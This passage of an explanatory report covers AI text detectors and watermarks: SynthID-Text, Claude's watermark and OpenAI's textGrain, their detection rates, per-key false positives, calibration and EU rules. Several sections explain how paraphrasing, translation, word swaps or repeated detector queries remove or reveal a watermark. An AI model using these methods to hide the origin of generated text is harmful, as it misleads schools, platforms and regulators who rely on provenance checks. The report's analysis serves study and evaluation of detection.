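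Commercial detectors have the same problem with new models, although retraining can fix it quickly. Pangram (2026) said in May that its detector had been labeling some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human-written, and released an update.

To keep false positives down, Pangram repeats a step it calls hard-negative mining. It runs the detector on large collections of human text, adds the wrongly flagged passages to the training examples, and retrains the detector. Pangram says this was necessary to get from 99 percent accuracy to 99.999 percent. The method can correct only the kinds of mistakes the detector makes on those collections. If they contain few essays by language learners, the detector will get little training on such essays.

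### Human drafts that a machine has polished

Suppose one student asks a chatbot for an essay and has a second chatbot paraphrase it. Another student writes an essay and asks the same second chatbot to improve the English. The second chatbot chose many of the final words in both essays, so a detector trained to recognize its style may flag both students, although only the first had a chatbot write the essay. Training the detector on paraphrased AI text can make this false accusation more likely, unless its examples of human writing include drafts polished by a chatbot.

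Light editing is easier to separate from full generation. According to eesel AI, Pangram says its latest version labels only 0.01 percent of student writing polished with Grammarly, Apple Intelligence or Gemini as fully AI-generated, down from 0.18 percent in the previous version. Glickenhaus and colleagues also report progress in recognizing human and AI passages in the same document. But polished student writing may still be labeled "AI-assisted" or similar, and the school has to decide whether that is an offense. Jabarian and Imas suggest a strict limit on false positives in education so that grammar tools are unlikely to trigger a flag, even though this means missing more AI text.

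Whether polishing with ChatGPT helps non-native writers avoid false accusations may depend on the detector. In the 2023 essays, a richer vocabulary from ChatGPT protected them from detectors that measured predictability, but the same help could lead a detector trained to recognize ChatGPT's style to flag their work.

Translation is even harder, because software chooses every word of the translated text, though a person may have written the whole original. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out that the documentation for Pangram 4.1 puts AI translations outside the detector's scope. A student who drafts in Chinese and submits a machine translation could therefore get a high score that the company doesn't claim is meaningful. The paper also warns against reading the percentage in a detector's report as the share of the text that AI wrote.

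## The watermarks in Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI had a working text watermark while schools were trying out post-hoc detectors, but chose not to use it. Scott Aaronson designed it there in the fall of 2022, and his colleague Hendrik Kirchner built and tested it. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson writes that OpenAI's leaders decided against it mainly because they worried that customers would dislike it and switch to a rival without one.

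OpenAI's surveys gave some support to that worry. Willison (2024) quotes a press report on internal documents from April 2023. People around the world favored an AI detection tool by four to one, but 69 percent of ChatGPT users expected such a tool to cause false accusations. Nearly 30 percent said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a competitor didn't.

In August 2024, OpenAI said publicly that its watermark was highly accurate and withstood localized changes, but was less robust when someone translated the text or had another language model reword it. A spokesperson quoted by BTW Media named two risks, "susceptibility to circumvention by bad actors" and harm to groups such as non-English speakers. Even a detector that made no mistakes could harm non-English speakers, because it would flag a student who had only asked ChatGPT to improve the English of their own essay.

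### The tournament in SynthID-Text

Google went ahead with a watermark for Gemini. Dathathri and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in October 2024. It chooses each token in four steps:

1. The software combines the key with the last four tokens and computes a series of scores for every candidate token. Each score is 0 or 1, and the standard setup has 30 per token.
2. It draws a large number of candidates according to the model's probabilities. A likely word can be drawn many times.
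3. It pairs the candidates. In each pair, the one with the higher first score advances, and a random draw settles ties.
4. The winners meet again and compare their second scores, and so on until one candidate is left. The software writes that token.

Here is a small tournament with three rounds and eight candidates, for the word after "The weather today is cold and". Suppose the key gives these scores:

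| Candidate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gray | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| overcast | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| windy | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The draw produces the pairs gray–overcast, gray–windy, overcast–gray and windy–gray. "Gray" beats "windy" twice. The other two pairs are ties. Suppose "overcast" wins one and "gray" wins the other. In round 2, "overcast" beats "gray" in one match, and the other match is "gray" against itself. "Gray" then wins the final. Two of the three scores for "gray" are 1, slightly more than the half expected by chance.

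A tournament with 30 rounds would need more than a billion candidates, so the software instead calculates how each round changes the probabilities. If the tokens that score 1 in a round have a combined probability of *a*, the round multiplies each of their probabilities by 2 − *a* and every other token's by 1 − *a*. When "gray" and "overcast" each have a probability of 0.5 and only "gray" scores 1, the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. Keys give "overcast" the higher score as often as "gray", so averaged over all keys, each word keeps its original probability.

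The chance that the chosen token scores 1 in the first round is

1/2 + (1 − Σp²)/4

where Σp² is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the tokens. For two equally likely words, the chance is 62.5 percent. If one word has a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, it is only 50.5 percent, which is why predictable text carries so little of the watermark.

The simplest detector recomputes the scores and averages them over all tokens and rounds. Unmarked text averages 0.5. A text of 200 tokens with 30 rounds has 6,000 scores, so the standard deviation of the average is about 0.006. An average of 0.526 is therefore four standard deviations above chance. Later rounds provide less evidence because earlier ones have narrowed the choice, so the paper also describes detectors that give the early rounds more weight.

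Google tested the watermark's effect on quality by watermarking part of Gemini's traffic and comparing users' ratings on nearly 20 million responses. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates showed no statistically significant difference, as Anthropic notes in its announcement.

The evidence on rewriting is much less favorable. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that edits and paraphrasing by a language model weaken the watermark. In Liang and colleagues' comparison, the heavier DIPPER paraphrase halved the watermark's detection rate. That comparison used text from an open model, so the rates for Gemini could be higher or lower.

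Google also released the code, according to InfoQ (2026). This doesn't reveal Gemini's watermark, because other developers use their own keys. Bray (2026) writes in *Text Watermarking* that the only thing a provider has to keep secret is the starting number for its random choices.

### What the EU requires

Willison argued in 2024 that a watermark was ineffective and a competitive disadvantage as long as people could switch to an unmarked model. A law that covers every provider removes much of the disadvantage. Aaronson had hoped that California would pass such a law, but the state exempted text, and the EU passed one first.

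Article 50(2) of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, requires providers to mark generated text in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Systems are exempt if they only help with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input.

Because the law requires only what is "technically feasible", it doesn't demand a watermark that nobody can remove, which would be hard to achieve given the impossibility results. A provider could still fall short if a clearly more robust method were available at a reasonable cost, and the comparisons of token watermarks give regulators some grounds to ask whether one is. For example, a fixed green list withstood paraphrasing much better than SynthID-Text did, though it is easier to reverse-engineer and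 may distort the writing.

The final Code of Practice, published in June 2026, is a voluntary way to meet these duties. Its robustness tests for signatories explicitly include paraphrasing. According to Anthropic, the code has around 190 signatories.

### Claude's watermark

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text. It has since extended the watermark to older models, and by early December all 19 models on its list supported it, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The watermark applies worldwide because, the company says, it has no durable way to limit it by region. It also covers text that customers get through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out that users can't turn it off.

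Text from six of the older models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the temperature or either of two settings that limit which tokens the model can choose. Someone who checks a text usually doesn't know which model or settings produced it, so this is another reason a negative result doesn't rule out Claude.

Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the watermark and a complete rewrite to remove it. According to its help page, the watermark may no longer be detectable after heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation, or when someone mixes the text into other writing. Anthropic also says that a text may no longer count as AI-generated if every word has been replaced. That is reasonable if a person replaced the words, but if another language model did, the text is still AI-generated even though it no longer carries Claude's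 watermark.

Few real rewrites replace every word. If Claude's version uses the four preceding tokens, as the published method does, randomly swapping a quarter of the tokens would leave about 24 percent of the surplus. Anthropic describes these only as "a few words that come before", and its public explanations contain no detection rates, so outsiders can't tell how long a lightly edited Claude text must be for the detector to find the mark.

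If Claude corrects only the grammar in someone's essay, the watermark can appear only in the corrections, which may be too few for a detector to find it. This reduces the danger that worried OpenAI in 2024, but by less as Claude rewrites more of the essay.

Anthropic and Aaronson differ somewhat on computer code. Anthropic says code generally contains less of the watermark than other text because many terms have to be exact, though the watermark can still appear in comments. Aaronson expects most code to leave plenty of room for a watermark, since programmers can vary names, spacing and the order of operations. Both could be right about different programs. A tool that renames variables and reformats a file would change many of those choices without affecting what the program does.

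### textGrain's entropy budget

OpenAI announced its own watermark, textGrain, on October 5, 2026. With Aaronson's method, the key and the preceding tokens fully determine the next token, so a model given the same prompt tends to give the same answer. textGrain leaves part of each choice of token to ordinary chance, and the part that the key may control is called the entropy budget.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, summarize the design in OpenAI's technical report. For each token, the software does the following:

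1. It uses the key and the preceding tokens to sort the vocabulary into blocks, much like the green and red lists.
2. It generates a table of random scores, with a row for each block and several columns, and selects one column.
3. It shifts probability toward blocks with high scores, within two limits. Averaged over the columns, each block must keep the probability the model gave it, and the key's influence must stay within the entropy budget.
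4. It draws a block from the adjusted probabilities in the selected column, and then a token from that block according to the model's own probabilities.

Suppose "gray" and "overcast" are the only options, are equally likely and fall into different blocks, and the table has two columns. One column then favors "gray" and the other favors "overcast" by the same amount. The budget determines how strongly:

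| Share of entropy the key may use | Chance of the favored word |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 76% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 100% | 100% |

With a budget of 0 percent there is no watermark, and with a budget of 100 percent the key alone decides between the two words. At 50 percent, the model still writes the word not favored by the key about one time in nine. Its answers therefore vary more than at 100 percent, but the watermark is harder to detect because some of the model's choices go against the key.

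The detector finds the score of each token's block and converts it to a number *Y* between 0 and 1, which is evenly distributed in unmarked text. It then adds up −ln(1 − *Y*) over the text, as Aaronson's detector does. If a context repeats, the detector counts only its first occurrence.

### Whether the budget costs too much evidence

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee studied what happens when editing leaves only a small share of the watermark and the model has little freedom in its choices. In a text of *n* tokens, they let the share of tokens that keep the watermark shrink as 1/nᵖ. The freedom, which is 1 minus the probability of the likeliest token, shrinks as 1/n^q. For a textGrain watermark with a fixed number of columns, and a budget that doesn't shrink too, reliable detection in long texts requires

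p + q < 1/2

while Aaronson's method requires only 2p + q < 1. Larger values of *p* mean heavier editing, so Aaronson's method tolerates more of it whenever *q* is above zero.

For example, if q = 0.2 and n = 10,000, the most likely token has a probability of about 84 percent at each position. Ignoring constant factors, a detector would need about 6 percent of the tokens to keep the watermark with textGrain, but only 2.5 percent with Aaronson's method. If q is zero, meaning the model's freedom doesn't shrink as texts get longer, the two limits are the same.

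These results are about very long texts, so they don't give a detection rate for a 300-word essay. They also don't contradict OpenAI's statement that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, because that comparison could have used ordinary prose with little editing, where the theorem predicts no clear disadvantage. But Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's documents give no figures for the comparison.

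Preserving randomness doesn't by itself cause the loss. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee constructed a simple watermark with the same entropy loss, and it remains detectable in a case where textGrain isn't. Adding columns to textGrain's table can also make detection easier if the budget is large enough, but each token then requires more computation.

A better detector could be part of the remedy. With a fixed number of columns, the sum test detects textGrain wherever any detector could as texts become very long. But when a constant share of the watermark survives, its miss rate falls more slowly than it could. With a growing number of columns, the sum test can miss a signal concentrated in a few very high scores. The paper proposes a test that checks for an excess of high scores at many cutoffs. This test needs only the scores that OpenAI's detector already computes, so OpenAI could adopt it without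 changing how its models write.

### OpenAI's detection rates

OpenAI published detection rates at a target false-positive rate of 1 percent. According to Rijo, its detector found the watermark in about 80 percent of 200-token psychology passages and about 95 percent of 400-token ones. Detection was substantially lower for mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. Rijo's headline gives a detection rate of 17 percent after 25 percent of the words change, and Rijo writes that the watermark mostly disappears when someone rewords or translates the text.

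The Code of Practice requires a watermark for texts longer than 200 tokens. At about that length, the detector catches only 80 percent of psychology passages, even before anyone has edited them.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how much evidence the edits remove. For 200 unmarked tokens, the detector's sum averages 200 and exceeds about 234 only 1 percent of the time. If the sums vary about as much in marked text, detecting 80 percent of passages implies an average of about 246, or 46 above chance, and detecting 17 percent implies about 221, or 21 above chance. The headline doesn't give the length of the edited passages. Changing a quarter of the words removed a little over half of the evidence if the passages were 200-token psychology texts, and nearly two-thirds if they had 400 tokens.

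This is close to what the word-swap formula predicts. With a quarter of the tokens replaced at random, 42 percent of the evidence should remain at a context width of two and 32 percent at a width of three. The fall from 80 to 17 percent happens mostly because the evidence was only a little above the threshold before editing, so it need not reflect any unusual weakness in textGrain. The unedited texts score about 3.3 standard deviations above chance, compared with 8.4 for the 200-token green-list texts from 2023. Those came from a small model with more freedom in choosing words, and the green list biased those choices more strongly.

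Under the same assumptions, with a quarter of the words changed, detection would return to about 80 percent if the text were longer, at around 1,000 tokens, or 750 words. That might help with a long report or essay, but not with a product review. After thorough paraphrasing, detection would probably require much more text.

The estimate for longer texts may be somewhat optimistic. If all passages had equally strong watermarks, doubling the length from 200 to 400 tokens should have raised detection from 80 percent to about 98 or 99 percent, but it rose only to 95 percent. Some passages probably contain many predictable words or repeated phrases, and extra length improves detection less in those passages.

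### Who can use the detectors

| | Gemini | Claude | ChatGPT and Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | SynthID-Text | A version of SynthID-Text | textGrain |
| Where it applies | Gemini's text models | Supported models, worldwide | Eligible EU users; optional for API customers anywhere |
| Who can check a text | Restricted access | Eligible organizations, in a private preview | Approved researchers and expert organizations |

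OpenAI planned to introduce the watermark for EU users over several weeks. On November 6, the consultancy TIMEWELL (2026) could not confirm that it had reached individual users. Developers anywhere can turn it on for selected models, but it is off by default. ChatGPT text generated in Paris and New York could therefore have different chances of detection, even if no one edits it.

Anthropic's list of eligible organizations includes regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organizations and some companies that have to check their own output. Anthropic plans to widen access. Aaronson had expected anyone to be able to check for Claude's watermark, but in early December people still had to apply. He also says that Google's restrictions made its watermark of limited use to colleagues who wanted to catch students cheating, and that he mostly refers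 them to Pangram.

OpenAI decides on applications case by case. It says it is keeping the detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". The detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, and doesn't identify the user or reveal the conversation.

Another reason to restrict access is that people could use a public detector to keep rewriting a text until the watermark no longer showed up, much as The Best Spinner's users could check their articles with Copyscape before posting them. Repeated queries could also help someone learn which words the key favors. But restrictions prevent most readers from checking any text, and outsiders from measuring how often the detectors fail. Bray complains that the provider can turn people away because it decides they aren't entitled to check or haven't paid enough.

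Each detector uses a different key, so someone with access to all of them would still have to run a text through each one. If the text combines paragraphs from several chatbots, only part of it can carry the watermark that a given detector tests for.

### Whether a removable watermark is worth having

The best argument for these watermarks is that most people won't try to remove them. According to Brookings, a realistic goal is to make evasion hard enough that most AI-generated content can be identified, mainly content from popular models. Aaronson agrees that translation or paraphrasing with an open model can remove a mark like Claude's, but he still considers watermarks worthwhile, partly because they needn't reduce the quality of the text.

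OpenAI's own figures suggest that the number of texts a detector flags depends heavily on how many people edit. Suppose a website receives 1,000 texts from ChatGPT, all like the 200-token psychology passages, and the 17 percent figure also applies to that length. If 900 are unedited and 100 have a quarter of their words changed, the detector flags about 737. If half are edited that way, it flags about 485. The website could use either count to estimate how much AI text it receives, but it would need some idea of how many texts people edited.

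Critics argue that the people it is most important to catch will remove the watermark. Goedecke says that text watermarks "can be trivially removed", and a commenter on Aaronson's post objects that they don't stop real criminals. Someone running a fraud or disinformation campaign has a reason to rewrite the text and can do it automatically. The detector would then mostly catch students and office workers who didn't know about the watermark or had no reason to remove it. Brookings also expects watermarks to be of limited use in high-stakes settings.

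Better watermarks could weaken this argument, but they have drawbacks. *Is Text Watermarking a lost cause?* argues that making a watermark robust makes it considerably less efficient, so detecting it takes more text. Aaronson expects watermarks based on meaning to be much harder to remove. The tests of AliMark give limited support for that, and checking whole sentences would slow down a chatbot.

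Some critics object to any watermark, however robust. The technology blogger John Gruber argued that only the user's needs should influence text written for that user, and he doubted that a signal could be detectable without affecting the meaning. Aaronson replied that the model was already choosing at random among many good versions, so using the key to make the random choices doesn't make the text worse. The Gemini ratings support him on average quality, but users can still object to a signal they didn't ask for and can't turn off, even if it contains no information about them.

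The EU's rules make watermarks more useful than they were when OpenAI shelved its own, because switching to another large provider no longer guarantees unmarked text. But people can still run open models without a watermark, or use them to paraphrase text from Claude or ChatGPT.

The disagreement is therefore partly about what the detector is for. A publisher that wants to label most of the unedited AI text it receives can accept many misses. A school that treats a negative result as proof of honest work can't accept them, because a student who paraphrased an entire essay would be more likely to pass than one who pasted in two paragraphs.

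## Whether the promised false-positive rate holds, and what it costs to guarantee it

Unlike a post-hoc detector, a watermark detector is supposed to have a false-positive rate that comes from theory, such as OpenAI's target of 1 percent. In November 2026, Dao and colleagues tested such targets and found that they often don't hold. One reason is that the theory averages over all possible keys, while a provider uses a single key. Another is that some detectors set their threshold using sample texts, and the same threshold can flag far more of a different kind of text.

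### One key instead of the average key

Suppose 90 percent of keys never flag unmarked text, and the other 10 percent flag a tenth of it. The average false-positive rate across keys is 1 percent, as promised. But a provider that draws one of the bad keys will wrongly flag 10 percent of unmarked texts for as long as it uses that key.

Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev (2026) give a more extreme example in *AutoMark*. A key sorts the vocabulary into 100 classes at random, and the detector flags every text whose last token is in the first class. Averaged over keys, it flags 1 percent of texts. But if a key puts the period in the first class, the detector flags most of what people write.

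Dao and colleagues tested whether individual keys keep to the promised false-positive rate in six text watermarks and three image watermarks. They drew 1,000 keys for each watermark and tried every text key on 11 collections of unmarked text, using the first 1,000 tokens of each of 10,000 documents per collection. The target rate was 1 percent, and they called a key bad if it flagged more than 1.5 percent of a collection. In a sample of that size, fewer than one key in 1,000 would exceed that limit by chance.

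Three of the watermarks used a context width of one: the green list, Aaronson's keyed sampling, and TextSeal, a variant of Aaronson's method that switches between two keys. About 10 percent of their keys were bad on ordinary web pages, and 14 to 15 percent on the worst collection. Their average false-positive rates stayed under 1 percent throughout, so all three would have passed a check of the average.

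Bad keys arise because unmarked texts have phrases in common. For example, if a key's green list after "the" happens to include many common nouns, almost every English text gains a few green tokens. Longer runs of words recur less often, so a wider context mostly solves the problem. When Dao and colleagues widened the context of a simplified green list from one token to four, the share of bad keys fell from 11.8 percent to zero on web pages and from 8.1 to 1.6 percent on Python code. Some keys remain bad on code because programmers copy long passages, such as license notices, from file to file.

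This makes the choice of context width harder, because a narrow context tolerates word swaps best but is also the most likely to produce a bad key. The team didn't test a fixed green list, which does well against paraphrasing, but the guarantee for a fixed list also averages over keys. In the earlier 200-token example, an unwatermarked text that uses "the" ten times gains about 7.5 extra green tokens if the key makes "the" green, which adds 1.2 to *z* unless the detector counts each word only once.

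textGrain and SynthID-Text both use the four preceding tokens. In the team's version of textGrain, no keys were bad on web pages or Wikipedia, and 4.4 percent were bad on code. A few keys had more than twice the promised rate.

### A threshold calibrated on the wrong text

The best-performing detector for SynthID-Text learns from examples how to weigh the scores, and no formula describes how unmarked text will score. The provider therefore sets the threshold by calibration, running the detector on a sample of unmarked texts and picking the score that only 1 percent of them exceed. Because calibration uses the provider's actual key, it can correct for a bad one, but only if later texts resemble the sample.

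Dao and colleagues calibrated each key on 10,000 passages from C4, a large collection of web pages, and then tried other kinds of text.

| Unmarked text | Average false-positive rate | Bad keys |
|---|---|---|
| Other C4 web pages | 1.1% | 0% |
| Wikipedia | 0.4% | 0% |
| Patents | 1.3% | 12.6% |
| Scientific papers | 2.0% | 95.3% |
| Enron emails | 10.7% | 100% |
| European Parliament proceedings | 20.4% | 100% |
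| Court opinions | 20.8% | 100% |
| Python code | 34.1% | 100% |

The worst key flagged more than 40 percent of the Python files. Every key was bad on the last four collections, so the provider couldn't solve the problem by drawing another key.

The fault lies in the detector, not the watermark. SynthID-Text's simpler detector averages the scores and uses a threshold derived from theory. Its average false-positive rate was between 0.97 and 0.99 percent on all 11 collections, and at most 5.1 percent of its keys were bad. It detected 97.8 percent of marked 1,000-token texts, compared with 100 percent for the calibrated detector. Google and Anthropic could therefore switch detectors without changing how their models write, although the gap in detection may be larger on short texts.

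Calibration also goes out of date. When the team calibrated keys on web pages from one year and tested them on pages from later years, SynthID's calibrated detector got worse faster than any other. Calibration can even do worse than relying on theory. Calibrating the green list on C4 raised its share of bad keys on code from 7.5 to 23.8 percent.

These results may not describe the detectors that companies run. Dao and colleagues rebuilt textGrain from OpenAI's technical report, and they inferred from Google's *Nature* paper that the deployed SynthID detector is the calibrated one. A provider may also have calibrated on code, emails and court opinions, which would remove the largest errors in the table but not errors on kinds of text the provider overlooked. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that no provider has published its calibration, so outsiders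 can't check.

Careful calibration can keep the false-positive rate below its target. *DenMark* (2026), which presents a semantic watermark for another type of language model, calibrates separately for texts of different lengths. With a target of 1 percent, none of its 100 test keys had a false-positive rate above 0.98 percent. But Dao and colleagues also found almost no bad keys when the test texts resembled the calibration texts, so the harder question is whether the rate holds when the texts differ.

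A provider calibrating a detector might overlook human writing that has been run through a paraphraser. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, ran an open-source SynthID detector on 184 paraphrases of human-written texts, and it flagged 10 of them, or 5.4 percent. They used a fixed threshold that wasn't set for a 1 percent false-positive rate, so the result is weak evidence about Gemini or Claude. It does suggest that calibration samples should include paraphrased human writing.

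### A stricter threshold that works for almost every key

For detectors that take their threshold from theory, Dao and colleagues recommend a correction. These detectors compute a p-value, which is the probability, averaged over keys, that an unmarked text would score at least as high as the text in question. A detector with a 1 percent target normally flags every text with a p-value of 0.01 or less. The corrected detector flags a text only if its p-value is at most

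α′ · δ

where α′ is the highest false-positive rate that a good key may have and δ is the largest share of keys that may exceed it. If both are 0.005, the threshold is 0.000025. For a green list, this raises the required *z* from 2.33 to about 4.06.

At the new threshold, the false-positive rate averaged over all keys is at most 0.000025. If more than 0.5 percent of keys each flagged more than 0.5 percent of unmarked texts, those keys alone would push the average above 0.005 × 0.005, which is 0.000025. So at least 99.5 percent of keys flag no more than 0.5 percent of unmarked texts. The provider has at most a 0.5 percent chance of drawing one of the other keys, and otherwise the chance of flagging a given unmarked text is at most 0.5 percent. The total chance of a false positive is therefore no more than the promised 1 percent.

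The argument uses no sample texts, so it still holds when the kind of text changes, as long as the p-values are right on average. Dao and colleagues also prove that no looser threshold gives the same guarantee for every possible watermark. The original green-list threshold of four standard deviations was already almost this strict.

On unedited texts of 1,000 tokens, the correction removed all the bad keys and usually reduced detection only slightly. The second column shows the share of bad keys on each watermark's worst collection before the correction.

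| Watermark | Bad keys before correction | Detected before | Detected after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 14.7% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| TextSeal | 14.2% | 99.1% | 97.6% |
| Aaronson's keyed sampling | 14.7% | 98.6% | 95.3% |
| SynthID-Text, simple detector | 5.1% | 97.8% | 93.4% |
| GaussMark, a watermark in the model's weights | 17.1% | 99.4% | 89.4% |
| textGrain, rebuilt | 4.5% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

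Different models wrote the texts for different watermarks, which explains part of the variation. The loss was larger on shorter passages. The paper didn't test rewritten passages.

The earlier example of random word swaps in a green-list text shows roughly what happens to rewritten text. The table assumes that the scores of rewritten texts vary around their average as much as those of unmarked texts do.

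| 200-token text | Average *z* | Flagged at 2.33 | Flagged at 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 8.2 | nearly all | nearly all |
| Quarter swapped, context width 1 | 4.6 | 99% | 71% |
| Quarter swapped, context width 2 | 3.4 | 86% | 25% |
| Quarter swapped, context width 4 | 1.9 | 33% | 2% |

The stricter threshold barely reduces detection of unedited text, because the evidence there far exceeds what detection requires. Rewriting removes most of that surplus, so by the same calculation, the 57.2 percent detection rate after DIPPER's heaviest paraphrase in 2023 would fall to about 6 percent.

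Guaranteeing the false-positive rate would reduce detection of OpenAI's watermark even in unedited text, from about 80 to roughly 12 percent on 200-token psychology passages. At 1,000 tokens, the same estimate puts detection at about 99.9 percent, which matches what Dao and colleagues measured. A provider can therefore offer this guarantee on long texts with almost no loss of detection, but on a 150-word paragraph it would lose most of its detections.

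The correction doesn't cover SynthID's calibrated detector. That detector computes its p-value from the text's rank among the calibration passages, so the p-value is meaningful only for texts similar to those passages. If the passages are web pages, a stricter threshold still guarantees nothing for a Python file. A strict threshold also requires many passages, because the smallest possible p-value with *n* passages is 1/(*n* + 1). A threshold of 0.000025 requires about 40,000 passages for each key.

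Gloaguen and colleagues had proposed a similar correction in September, with a looser limit. They allow up to 5 percent of keys to exceed the 1 percent target, which requires a *z* of about 3.3. Requiring a proof can also lower detection. They had AI models design new watermarks, and only the designs from GPT-6 Astra came with a proof for fixed keys. When the researchers loosened the thresholds of its best designs until they merely passed a test on sampled keys, detection of paraphrased texts of 200 to 300 tokens rose by 13 to 15 percentage points. A provider could use the looser thresholds and test its own key, but it would then again depend on having tested the right kinds of text.

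### Whether a better test could recover the lost detections

A detector can sometimes miss fewer marked texts at the same false-positive rate by using the evidence more efficiently. For example, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee propose a test with many cutoffs for textGrain. In textGrain's default setup, this test can lower the miss rate when a constant share of the watermark survives, but it can't detect the watermark in heavily edited long texts on which OpenAI's own test fails.

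textGrain's detector gives each token a number *Y*, and the test counts how many of these values are above each of several cutoffs. In unmarked text, half of the values should be above 0.5, a quarter above 0.75, and so on. For each cutoff, the test measures how surprising the excess over the expected count is, subtracts a penalty for trying several cutoffs, and keeps the largest result. It flags the text if that result exceeds ln(1/α), where α is the target false-positive rate. For a target of 1 percent, the limit is about 4.6.

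The new test provably keeps to its false-positive target on texts of any length, but its improvement in detection is proved only for very long ones. At the cutoff of 0.5, it flags a 200-token text when at least 123 tokens are above the cutoff. A test that used only this cutoff, with exact probabilities, would need 117. The new test therefore gives up some sensitivity in exchange for flexibility, and on short texts this could cancel the gain. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee report no detection rates on real passages, so it isn't clear how long a text must be before the new test does better.

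It doesn't solve the problem of bad keys either, because the theory assumes new random values at every scored position. It also produces a p-value, so it should be possible to combine it with Dao and colleagues' correction. The limit would then rise from 4.6 to about 10.6, with the same kind of loss on short or heavily edited texts.

### What a flag means

Even if the false-positive rate is exactly 1 percent, the share of flags that are wrong can be much higher. Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, and 100 of them carry OpenAI's watermark. The detector wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 900, or 9 essays. How many of the 100 it catches depends on whether the students edited them. The table below uses OpenAI's detection rates of 80 and 17 percent.

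| | Unedited | A quarter of words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Marked essays flagged | 80 | 17 |
| Unmarked essays flagged | 9 | 9 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 90% | 65% |
| Marked essays among those not flagged | 20 of 911 (2.2%) | 83 of 974 (8.5%) |

Editing watermarked text reduces the number of correct flags but leaves the number of false ones unchanged. If more students reword what ChatGPT gives them, a larger share of the flags will fall on students who didn't use it.

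If the marked essays are edited, the school learns almost nothing when an essay passes the check. The chance that the essay carries the watermark falls only from 10 percent to 8.5 percent.

The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how common marked essays are. If only 10 of the 1,000 carry the watermark and none are edited, the detector flags 8 of them and about 10 unmarked essays, so most of its flags are wrong. A bad key increases that share by raising the false-positive rate. With 100 marked essays and a rate of 2 percent, the detector flags 18 unmarked essays, and after editing slightly more than half of all flags are wrong.

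A detector with the false-positive rate that Dao and colleagues found for SynthID would wrongly flag about 300 of 900 unmarked programming assignments. It might also catch few marked ones, since Nemecek and colleagues found that SynthID-Text's detection on code was close to chance. If so, a flag on code would be nearly worthless as evidence.

Even a correct flag may fall on a student who only asked a chatbot to polish their own essay.

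### Which errors each use can tolerate

Researchers who study large collections can tolerate both kinds of error if they know the rates, because they don't need to be right about any single text. They can estimate the share of marked texts as

(share flagged − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In the unedited example, the detector flags 89 of 1,000 essays, and the formula gives (0.089 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), which is the correct 10 percent. If half of the marked essays were edited without the researchers' knowledge, their estimate would be about 6 percent. They can measure the false-positive rate directly by running the detector on human-written texts from the same source that predate the watermark. This test also reveals a bad key. The detection rate is harder to measure because it depends on how much people rewrite.

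A platform that labels posts can usually accept many misses, but its false positives add up. If people write a million unmarked posts a day, a 1 percent rate means 10,000 wrong labels daily. At Dao and colleagues' stricter threshold, an average key would produce at most 25, and a key that barely counts as good would produce 5,000. The platform could check only long posts, where the stricter threshold causes few extra misses, and let people contest a label. It should also test the detector on each language and type of post it hosts, because a threshold that works for restaurant reviews may not work for code or legal advice.

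A student can lose a degree over a false accusation, so a school needs a false-positive rate much lower than 1 percent. At 1 percent, a student who writes 40 essays without AI has about a one in three chance of being flagged at least once, if the errors are independent. They may not be, because the detector uses the same key every time and could repeatedly flag a student whose favorite phrases happen to match it. A second flag would then be weaker evidence of AI use than if the errors were independent.

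Schools could decide how many false accusations they can accept before comparing detectors, as Jabarian and Imas did with post-hoc detectors. For watermarks, they would need error rates measured with the provider's actual key on student writing, including paraphrased and translated work. Tamim and Khan point out that US federal courts also consider a method's known error rate when deciding whether to admit scientific evidence. Dao and colleagues advise against calibrated detectors wherever a false positive has serious consequences, which would rule out the one they believe Google and Anthropic use. A flag from any of these detectors may be a good reason to ask a student for drafts and notes, but it isn't enough to prove misconduct.
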